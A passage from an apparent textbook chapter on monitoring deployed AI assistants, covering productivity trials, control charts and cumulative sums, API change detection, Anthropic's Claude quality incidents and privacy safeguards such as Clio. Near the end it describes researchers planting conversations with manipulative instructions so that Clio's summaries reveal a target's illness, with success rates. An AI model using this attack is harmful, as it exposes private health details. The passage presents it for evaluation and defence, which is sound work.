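| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both estimates from the second trial suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero. The more basic problem, and the reason METR calls the data an unreliable signal, is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

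The missing people and tasks are probably those for which AI saves the most time, so the true speedup is likely larger than the estimates. The first trial may have had a smaller version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

Other problems arose after tasks were randomly assigned. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI, which damages the comparison differently from held-back tasks. Some developers found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR plans to try shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and random assignment of whole developers instead of single tasks. It notes that assigning whole developers would make it even harder to recruit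 people who don't want to work without AI.

Surveys can reach people who refuse such trials, but the answers need checking. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to finish tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as an interactive chart that nobody needed. METR's researchers examined seven people who reported very large increases in value. They could see public output from two, and were confident that both had overstated the increase.

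More recent company data also show why a feeling of productivity is not enough. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the software company Faros AI's data on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains had persisted as of May 2026, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster. These data don't directly test Copilot's acceptance rate, but they suggest that a measure taken when a developer accepts code can miss extra work and problems that appear later, often for a colleague.

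### When the shop needs an experiment

Linked records can establish the cause of a single failure if they include every step that led to it. In the earlier refund session, the trace and the ledger together show that the refund failed because the card had expired, so the shop doesn't need a trial to explain that case.

It is much harder to learn from records alone whether a feature helps customers in general. Suppose the assistant has a "more detail" button, and refund questions fail 15% of the time and order-status questions 3% of the time, whether or not anyone presses it. If refund questions make up three quarters of the sessions with a press and one quarter of those without, 12% of the sessions with a press fail, compared with 6% of the others. The button then seems to do harm, even though pressing it doesn't change the failure rate for either type of question.

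In this example the shop can compare sessions with the same task and see that the button makes no difference. But customers may also press the button because they are already confused, and no event records confusion directly.

An experiment deals with such hidden differences. The shop shows the button to a random half of its customers, then compares everyone assigned to each half, including those who never press it. Comparing only the people who pressed the button with everyone else would bring the hidden differences back. The shop should choose the outcome and the waiting period before the experiment starts.

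Reading sessions by hand would usually be too slow a way to compare the two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 4% to 3%, the shop would need about 5,300 sessions in each group, or 530 hours of reading in total. A better measure is an outcome that software can check in every session, such as whether each promised refund appears in the ledger. Reviewers can then read a small random sample from both groups to find out why the results differ.

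Some experiments would be wrong to run without people's knowledge. Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and choose to take part. It would also be wrong for the shop to deliberately give customers a false return period to measure how much money they lose, even with a large budget and a good design. The shop can only compare customers who happened to receive a wrong answer with similar customers who received the right one, and the two groups may differ in ways that its log doesn't record.

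## Detecting a change over time and finding its cause

An experiment can measure the effect of a planned change. But many changes are unplanned, such as a vendor's model update or new customers brought in by a sale, and the shop will notice these only if it tracks its measures over time. A regression is a worsening caused by a change to the system. Drift is a gradual change in a measure, whether the system, its users or the measuring instrument has changed. The shop first has to decide whether a measure has really changed, and then find the cause, because regression and drift can look the same on a chart.

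### Baselines and weekly cycles

Suppose 1% of the shop's sessions normally include a thumbs-down, and yesterday 1.2% did (all figures about the shop are invented). Whether this increase matters depends on how much the rate usually varies. With about 14,000 sessions a day, chance alone would give the daily rate a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 14,000), or about 0.08 percentage points. The actual rate varies more because one late delivery van can annoy fifty customers at once, so the shop should measure the variation in its own past data.

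Some of that variation depends on the day of the week. If complaints pile up over the weekend, the rate might average 1.3% on Mondays and 0.8% on Sundays, and comparing each day with the day before would raise an alarm every Monday. To correct for this, the shop can subtract each weekday's usual difference from the overall average. A Monday at 1.4%, a tenth of a point above the usual Monday, then counts as 1.1%. This takes a few months of data, because eight weeks contain only eight Mondays. The shop should leave weeks with a big sale or a known fault out of the baseline.

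*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, shows that a poorly measured baseline can cause false alarms. If a factory estimates the standard deviation from a typical trial run of 25 small samples, the estimate is too low about half the time, and more than 10% too low about one time in ten. An estimate that is too low puts the alarm limits too close to the average, and staff waste time looking for causes that don't exist. Widening the limits reduces these false alarms and delays real ones only slightly.

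### Control charts and cumulative sums

Suppose that, after the weekday adjustment, the shop's thumbs-down rate averages 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. A control chart, which Walter Shewhart invented at Bell Labs in the 1920s, plots each day's rate between two limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the average. The shop's limits are 0.7% and 1.3%, and it investigates any day outside them. The chart detects a large jump quickly. But if the rate settles at 1.1%, nearly every day stays within the limits, and the first alarm comes after 44 days on average.

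A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small shifts sooner because it adds up the excess from day to day. The shop first expresses each day's rate as a number of standard deviations from the baseline:

y = (today's rate − baseline) ÷ standard deviation

It then updates a running sum, C:

**C today = max(0, C yesterday + y − k)**

The allowance k is usually half the shift the operator wants to detect, so for a shift of one standard deviation it is 0.5. Subtracting it pulls the sum C back towards zero when only chance is at work. The sum cannot go below zero, so a run of good days does not hide a later rise. The alarm goes off when C exceeds a threshold h, here 5. In the following run, the true rate rises to about 1.15% from day 5.

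| Day | Adjusted rate | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.92% | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.08% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.98% | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.21% | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 1.09% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1.18% | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 1.14% | 1.4 | 5.3: alarm |

The alarm comes on the fifth day of the higher rate, although no single day goes above 1.3%. The sum was last at zero on day 4, which suggests that the change began on day 5, so the shop can look for a release on that date. The date is only an estimate, and it can be wrong. In the textbook chapter's example, the average rises at the eighth measurement and the alarm comes at the twelfth, but the sum has been above zero since the second, so the same method would date the change six measurements too early.

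A second sum with the signs reversed detects falls. The shop should investigate those too, because thumbs-downs also fall when the button stops working.

The table gives the average number of days until an alarm, using the chapter's figures. The last column is for an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives the latest day a weight of 0.4 and earlier days progressively smaller weights.

| True shift, in standard deviations | Control chart | Cumulative sum | Weighted average |
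|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The cumulative sum detects small shifts much faster than an ordinary control chart and large ones slightly more slowly, so many operators use both. After a repair, they can start the sum at half the threshold instead of zero to detect a failed repair sooner. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from about 10 days to 6, but false alarms come every 430 days instead of every 465.

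These figures assume normally distributed data, a known baseline and days that don't influence each other. ISO's international standard *Control charts* (2021) also covers cumulative sums for yes-or-no data, which would include thumbs-downs. An operator who tracks 50 independent measures with such sums should expect a false alarm about every nine days.

### System, users, tasks or instrument

An alarm that isn't false can have four kinds of cause, and three methods help to tell them apart.

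| What changed | Example | Fixed test prompts | Gradual rollout to random customers | Comparison by segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | A new version misreads dates | Results worsen, if the prompts involve dates | Customers on the new version do worse | The change appears only on the new version |
| Users | A sale brings first-time customers | Results stay the same | Both groups change alike | The change shrinks among returning customers |
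| Tasks | A product recall triples refund requests | Results stay the same | Both groups change alike | The change shrinks within each task |
| Instrument | The shop moves the survey question | Results stay the same | Both groups change alike | All segments that see the question change on the same day |

Several causes can act at once. Suppose that over a month, refunds rise from 25% to 40% of a shop's sessions. The failure rate for refunds rises from 15% to 18%, while the rate for all other requests stays at 3%. The overall failure rate rises from 6% to 9%. To separate the two changes, the shop can apply the new failure rates to the old mix of tasks, which gives 0.25 × 18% + 0.75 × 3% = 6.75%. Without the change in tasks, the overall rate would have risen by only 0.75 percentage points, but the shop would still need to find the fault in refunds.

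Fixed test prompts keep users and tasks constant. The shop could run the same 200 test conversations on the live system every night, using a test account, and have software compare the orders with the correct ones. If these results hold steady while thumbs-downs double, the shop should look first for a change in its customers, their tasks or the survey. If an automated grader scores the test answers, it should also rescore a stored set of old answers, since the grader can drift too.

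*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends test cases like these to companies that rent a model, because a vendor's update can change an application's behaviour without warning. It also recommends requesting a fixed version of the model where the vendor offers one, although this doesn't guarantee that nothing changes.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies serve particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the reply's most likely first tokens (words or pieces of words). These probabilities vary even when the model stays the same, because servers process requests in changing batches and on different machines. The researchers therefore compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24 and flagged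 only differences far beyond the endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace return such probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the text alone. It searches for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to come first in the response, so that even a tiny change in the model can make one of them come first every time. Daily tests of 53 endpoints over 23 days detected eight lasting changes. A provider's public list of changes directly confirmed one, in which requests for one Mistral model had started going to an entirely different model. Hourly tests would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year.

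These cheap probes can show that a model or its servers changed, but not what changed or whether the answers are worse. The shop could run one every hour and start the 200 test conversations whenever it detects a change.

Test prompts can also miss a fault that affects only some servers. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, there is a 45% chance that none of 100 test prompts will reach it (0.992^100). Even if one does, the result may be a single bad answer, which could be mistaken for random variation. The shop should send a full set of test prompts to each server group.

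In a gradual rollout, the shop gives a new version to a random 5% of customers before anyone else. Both groups see the same sale and answer the same survey, so any difference between them comes from the new version or from chance. With 5,000 sessions on the new version and 95,000 on the old in one week, the shop would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in thumbs-downs from 1% to 1.5%. A rollout only tests changes that the operator knows about, and a worse version can still score better on the chosen measure, as happened when trial users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

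### Three bugs in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to report worse answers from Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models.

| Bug | Began | Models | Effect | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Requests went to the wrong type of server and got worse answers | Fix released from 4 September |
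| Output corruption | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Change reversed on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August (the account gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out | Change reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic finished releasing the fix on its own platform on 16 September, six weeks after the error began, and on Amazon's platform on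 18 September.

A small share of requests can affect a large share of users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of being affected. The errors were not independent, however, because routing was "sticky". Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing.

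The compiler bug was the hardest to reproduce. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for one type of chip sometimes dropped the most probable token when Claude was choosing the next one, and added a workaround. In August 2025, engineers thought they had fixed the underlying cause, a mismatch in numerical precision, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

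Anthropic gives several reasons why it took so long to find the bugs. The first complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and the company opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the increase with a routine traffic change made that day.

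Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. If a stray character breaks a line of code and Claude repairs it two steps later, a test that checks only the finished program records a success. The user may have seen the error and paid for the extra steps.

Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis. They limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protected users but kept engineers from seeing the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on its production systems, and better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

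### How much data an overall rate needs

The routing error's shares of 0.8% and 16% can show how hard such a fault would be to detect in the shop's thumbs-downs. Suppose that a normal session has a 1% chance of a thumbs-down and a session on a faulty server has a 3% chance. If 0.8% of sessions are affected, the overall rate is

0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 3% = 1.016%

To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, the shop needs roughly this many sessions in each group:

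n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

| Comparison | Rates | Sessions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, 0.8% of sessions affected | 1% and 1.016% | About 6.1 million in each period |
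| Before and after, 16% affected | 1% and 1.32% | About 17,600 in each period |
| Affected and unaffected sessions | 1% and 3% | About 765 in each segment |

At 100,000 sessions a week, the first comparison would need 61 weeks of data from before the fault and another 61 from after it. The fault raises the rate across all sessions so little that the increase is hard to distinguish from chance variation. The shop could collect 765 affected sessions in less than a week, since 0.8% of 100,000 is 800.

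The shop can make the third comparison only if its software logged which type of server handled each session. Suppose the log recorded only the region, and the faulty servers handled 8% of sessions in one region. That region's thumbs-down rate would be 1.16%, and the shop would need about 65,500 sessions from that region and the same number from an unaffected one. Segmenting by region is much better than not segmenting at all, but far less useful than segmenting by server type.

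The formula also assumes that sessions are independent. With sticky routing, one customer could produce five bad sessions and five thumbs-downs. If each customer had five sessions and the correlation between a customer's sessions were 0.2, the shop would need 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many sessions, or about 1,380 in each segment. Counting each customer once avoids most of this problem.

Comparing many segments produces more false alarms. If the shop tests 40 segments at the 5% level, it should expect two alarms even when nothing is wrong. Using a stricter level of 5% ÷ 40 for each test solves this, but raises the number of sessions needed from 765 to about 1,600. Starting with a few segments that recent releases could have affected takes fewer sessions. Choosing those segments requires a dated list of every change, including routine ones such as moving traffic between servers.

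The two segments also need to be alike in other respects. In Anthropic's case, the servers for long texts also handled the long requests they were meant for, which were probably harder than average. Comparing all requests on those servers with all requests elsewhere would have mixed up the effect of the server with the effect of the task. A fair comparison would use only short requests on both types of server.

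### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users complained about Claude again, this time mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the complaints to three changes to the software around the model.

| Dates | Change | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March – 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
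| 26 March – 10 April | Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn after a long pause | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| 16 – 20 April | New instruction to write less | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Lower coding quality |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, lowering the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained, and Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Most people still kept the medium default, which an operator could easily have misread as approval. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change and called it the wrong trade-off.

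The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer back to why it made an edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's pause, Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, but the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

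The third change was an instruction to the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. But Anthropic released the instruction together with a new model, Opus 4.7, so anyone who compared Opus 4.7 with its predecessor would have seen the effects of both at once.

The three changes affected different users on different dates, and the combined result looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The deletion bug did not affect users who never paused for an hour, and the first change did not affect those who had set the effort to high by hand. Complaints also continued between faults. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described widespread frustration on 14 April. By Anthropic's dates, the company had already reversed or fixed the first two changes, and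 the third was still two days away. Some users may not have installed the update yet, and people keep talking about bad sessions for days or weeks afterwards. The total number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to when a fault starts or ends.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chip company AMD, tried to measure the decline from 6,852 logged session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that from late February into early March, Claude had moved from reading several files before an edit towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread part of the data. He said that the software had stopped showing users all of the model's reasoning, but that the reasoning itself hadn't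 been reduced.

If Cherny was right about the display, Laurenzo's measure of reasoning could have fallen without any change in the model. That doesn't explain the whole finding, because the number of files Claude reads before an edit doesn't depend on how much reasoning is visible. Anthropic had also lowered the default effort in early March. The analysis probably mixed a change in the system with a change in how it was measured. The tool calls are more reliable evidence, but they could also reflect a change in the kind of work that Laurenzo and her colleagues gave Claude.

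### What exposed the faults

Anthropic credits users who submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. The deletion bug had got past the company's human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and daily use by staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which a quick test never produces. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displays reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

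Engineers found the writing limit through an ablation, removing one line at a time from Claude Code's instructions and measuring the difference on a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the newer model, Opus 4.7, could not be the whole explanation.

Comparing resumed sessions with uninterrupted ones might have exposed the deletion bug sooner, if Anthropic had logged pauses. Sessions that people resume after an hour may be harder than others, so an analyst should compare each group with its own past. Suppose the failure rate rose from 6% to 10% in resumed sessions after 26 March but stayed at 4% in uninterrupted ones (these figures are invented). The stable rate in uninterrupted sessions would make a general change in users or in the measuring instrument an unlikely cause. An engineer could then look for releases around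 26 March that affected resumed sessions.

In each incident, three causes overlapped, complaints at first looked like normal variation, and evaluations missed the problem. One incident lasted six weeks and the other nearly seven. But the faults were in different places, so the same tests would not have found both.

| | August–September 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the faults | The servers and software that run the models | Claude Code's settings, memory and instructions |
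| Most useful segments | Server type, chip type, model | Effort setting, long pauses, version of the instructions |
| Why evaluations missed them | They were noisy, and Claude often recovered from mistakes | They were too narrow, and test conditions differed from real use |
| Most useful live test | The same prompts on each type of server | Long tasks in the public version of Claude Code, some with a pause of over an hour |

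In 2026, Anthropic immediately confirmed that the API other companies use to reach its models was unaffected, so test prompts sent directly to the models would have shown nothing wrong. Willison (2026), an independent developer, likewise concluded that the complaints reflected real problems but that the models had not caused them. An operator therefore has to test the whole product as customers use it.

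Anthropic's planned changes would address some of these gaps. More of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public, and every change to the instructions will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Changes that might reduce quality will also go through a gradual rollout and a soak period, which allows time for slow problems to appear. Rolling out the writing limit separately might have revealed its effect before all users had it. The routing error of 2025 would have been harder to catch this way, because it affected few requests until a second, routine change made it worse.

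Operators also need to keep checking after a repair. InfoQ cites a Reddit user who reported that the instructions to write less were still present after Anthropic said it had removed them. This is one person's account, but an operator can easily check such a claim by logging the version of the instructions with every session.

Sometimes an investigation of a decline doesn't find one main cause. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's team for the coding agent Codex looked into similar complaints and found no single large problem that would explain a consistent decline (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). The team believes that several smaller faults combined with shifts in behaviour over time, some of them encouraged by new features.

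## Protecting the people who are recorded

To find the faults behind users' complaints, engineers need to see what users typed and what the system answered. Privacy controls slowed Anthropic's diagnosis in 2025, but they also protected users who had never agreed to let a stranger read their conversations. Every operator has to decide how much delay to accept for the sake of privacy.

### What people type into an assistant

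A *Halo* log that records a fall into the lava would embarrass hardly anyone if it leaked, but a log of a conversation can be more sensitive. Suppose a customer of the invented shop wants to return a walking frame. She explains that her mother has died, names the hospital and asks whether the refund can go to her brother's account. The shop needed only the order number, but it now holds private facts about three people, two of whom never contacted it.

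*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) used an automated grader to check 5,000 conversations with Claude and found that about 10% contained details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that models will handle more private information as people use them for sensitive purposes such as therapy.

Playtesters came to Microsoft's lab by appointment and knew that the researchers were recording them. People who take part in Anthropic's research interviews also agree to be studied, and their choices during the session limit what Anthropic may share with outside researchers or journalists. An ordinary customer asking for a refund has at most accepted the terms of service. If she mentions her brother, he hasn't agreed to anything, so asking users for consent doesn't protect him.

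Employees have less choice about being recorded than customers, who can shop elsewhere. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers employees' consent unlikely to be freely given, because refusing an employer can have consequences. Suppose an employee asks the shop's internal assistant how to word a request for sick leave. A manager who reads the transcript learns about an illness the employee hadn't disclosed. Staff who expect this will take such questions to a chatbot on their own phones, so heavier monitoring can reduce what the employer sees. The shop should keep transcripts away from line managers and state in writing that they won't be used in appraisals.

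### Storing less and showing it to fewer people

| Protection | How it helps | What monitoring loses |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Deleted text can't leak | Evidence of faults that come to light late |
| Removal of identifiers | Reviewers don't learn who wrote a message | Links between sessions, and details needed for checks |
| Restricted access | Fewer people read private messages | Speed, and the help of engineers who know the system |
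| Opt-in sharing | The operator reads only what users offer | A representative sample |
| On-device processing | The text stays on the user's device | The chance to check or redo a label |

Deleting recorded text after a short period can remove evidence of a fault before the operator repairs it. A routing error on Anthropic's own platform lasted from 5 August to 16 September 2025. If an operator with a similar fault deleted all text after 30 days, it would have lost the first 12 days of bad answers by the day of the repair. The operator could keep daily counts for longer to help date the start of the fault, but nobody could read the deleted answers.

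**Removal of identifiers.** Software can replace names, addresses and card numbers with placeholders, but the rest of a message may still identify someone. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) takes three criteria for anonymous data from the Board's draft guidelines. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other information about that person, or infer something specific about them. A message from "the only vet on the island" fails the first criterion even if it contains no name.

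Software also misses some personal information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had Claude Haiku 3 summarise 100 invented medical chats and told it to leave out personally identifiable information. The summaries still included the person's age in 22% of cases and the disease in 49%. The instructions gave names and locations as examples, so the model may not have treated a disease as identifying.

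If the software removes order numbers too, a reviewer can't compare the assistant's promises with the order records, so the shop should run that comparison first, store the result and then remove the numbers.

**Opt-in sharing.** Suppose 4,000 of the shop's 100,000 weekly sessions concern medical aids. If a tenth of those customers and half of all others share their transcripts, medical aids will make up 0.8% of the shared transcripts, compared with 4% of all sessions. Faults that affect these customers may do the most harm, but they will be hard to find.

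**On-device processing.** If the model runs on the customer's phone, the phone can label each session and send only the label. The shop's assistant runs on servers, so the customer's words reach the shop anyway. The phone could still send a label such as "waited 40 seconds" instead of a screen recording.

### How Clio summarises conversations

An operator can also look only at descriptions and counts of whole groups of sessions. Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, does this in six steps:

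1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user asked for, leaving out private details. Ordinary software computes simple attributes, such as the number of turns.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups answers with similar numbers.
3. The system drops every group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
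4. A second model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. An auditing model removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
6. A model sorts the groups into broader categories for analysts to browse.

For the shop, one result might be "Customers ask why a refund is late", with a count of 4,200 sessions. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, so the shop could process a week of conversations for about $50.

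Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations it had generated, covering 20 topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, it assigned 84% correctly. To test privacy, Anthropic used an automated grader, which found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the items produced by the first step, and none of the group summaries. The grader had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples, but Anthropic had inserted the private details in those examples.

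Mistakes are hard to catch when nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's own traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected the wording had misled the model.

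Questions about failure are especially risky because a model required to name a problem in every conversation will report one, however small. A shop that asked only "What did the assistant do wrong?" could get 100,000 reported faults a week. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable".

### Why small groups matter

Suppose 40 customers a week write to the shop in Welsh, and the assistant misreads dates in that language, so 30 of the 40 sessions fail. If the system drops groups of fewer than 50 sessions, nobody sees the Welsh group. If it instead combines these sessions with 1,960 in other languages, 5% of which fail, the overall failure rate is 6.4%. An analyst would see a slight rise but not that 75% of the Welsh sessions failed. Pooling two weeks of data would bring the Welsh group to 80 sessions, but by then another 30 customers would have had the same trouble.

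Some failures never form a group of their own. Clio groups conversations by the answer to a question, usually about what the user wanted. Each week the shop's assistant promises 200 replacements without ordering them, and those conversations would be scattered across groups about kettles, toasters and lamps. To bring them together, the shop would have to ask whether the assistant promised an action, which it would think to do only if it already suspected the fault.

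Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, even when the consequences could be serious. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and it can link the results to accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see these results. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that employees get no access to raw conversations, but this applies to the study of broad patterns, not to the search for misuse. The shop could similarly show large groups to the whole company and small ones only to two trained reviewers.

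Dropping small groups from a report doesn't always hide them. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a report on 100 conversations lists 70% as low in frustration and 29% as medium, so readers can work out that the remaining conversation was high.

### Planted conversations

Before publishing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave it to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users. They identified none, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in future studies. This will also make rare failures harder to see.

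Annamalai and colleagues tested a more active attacker on their own copy of Clio. The attacker knows a few facts about a person and plants conversations that resemble that person's and contain instructions meant to manipulate the models. The person's conversation may then be grouped almost entirely with planted ones. Such a group meets the minimum size, and its summary can reveal the person's illness.

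The researchers hid each of 100 invented medical chats among 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom. A language model given only those facts guessed the illness correctly in 22% of cases. When Claude models ran the copy of Clio, the simplest attack raised this to 34%. A more cautious version gave an answer for only 17% of the chats but was right every time. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen models, for which nobody had adapted Clio's instructions. With 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, the cautious attack still worked on 2% of the chats with Claude models. Across four families of models, the attack extracted an illness from 163 summaries, and Clio's auditing step flagged none of them.

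Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to justify the reward. It announces the dates of a sample only after the study, draws the sample at random from a very large number of conversations, and has staff review the summaries. If it sampled one conversation in 1,000 (an invented rate), an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know about a study in advance, and that malicious users reportedly already have very large numbers of conversations with Claude.

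Random sampling seems the strongest of these defences, because planting more conversations doesn't make the sample more likely to include the target's conversations. But a shop that summarises all its sessions wouldn't have this protection.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protection rests on tests, and a new kind of attack can get past it. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much any one record can change what a program publishes. Take two sets of sessions, D and D′, that differ in a single session. A program M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible reports,

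**Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ**

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. Leaving δ aside, at ε = 0.1 including one session can make any report at most 1.11 times as likely, so a reader learns almost nothing about whether that session was included. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 25 it is 72 billion, which is practically no guarantee.

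A program can achieve this for a count by adding random noise. Laplace noise, which is commonly used, has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, or about 14 when ε = 0.1. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of 3,000 late refunds, but the 30 failed Welsh sessions could easily be reported as 15 or 45, and a week with no failures could also be reported as 15.

Monitoring makes the problem harder because the shop reports every week. If each report uses ε = 0.1, a customer who appears in all 52 weeks has only ε = 5.2 protection over the year. Protecting a customer with 20 sessions in one week also takes 20 times as much noise as protecting a customer with one session equally well.

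*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), built at Google, is a differentially private system of the same kind as Clio. *SHIP* (2026), which tests several differentially private methods, explains how Urania works. A model extracts a summary and keywords from each conversation, and the system groups similar conversations. It then counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and selects the most frequent keywords. It also adds noise to the size of each group. Urania writes its descriptions from the selected keywords, so it doesn't depend on a model to notice and remove every private detail.

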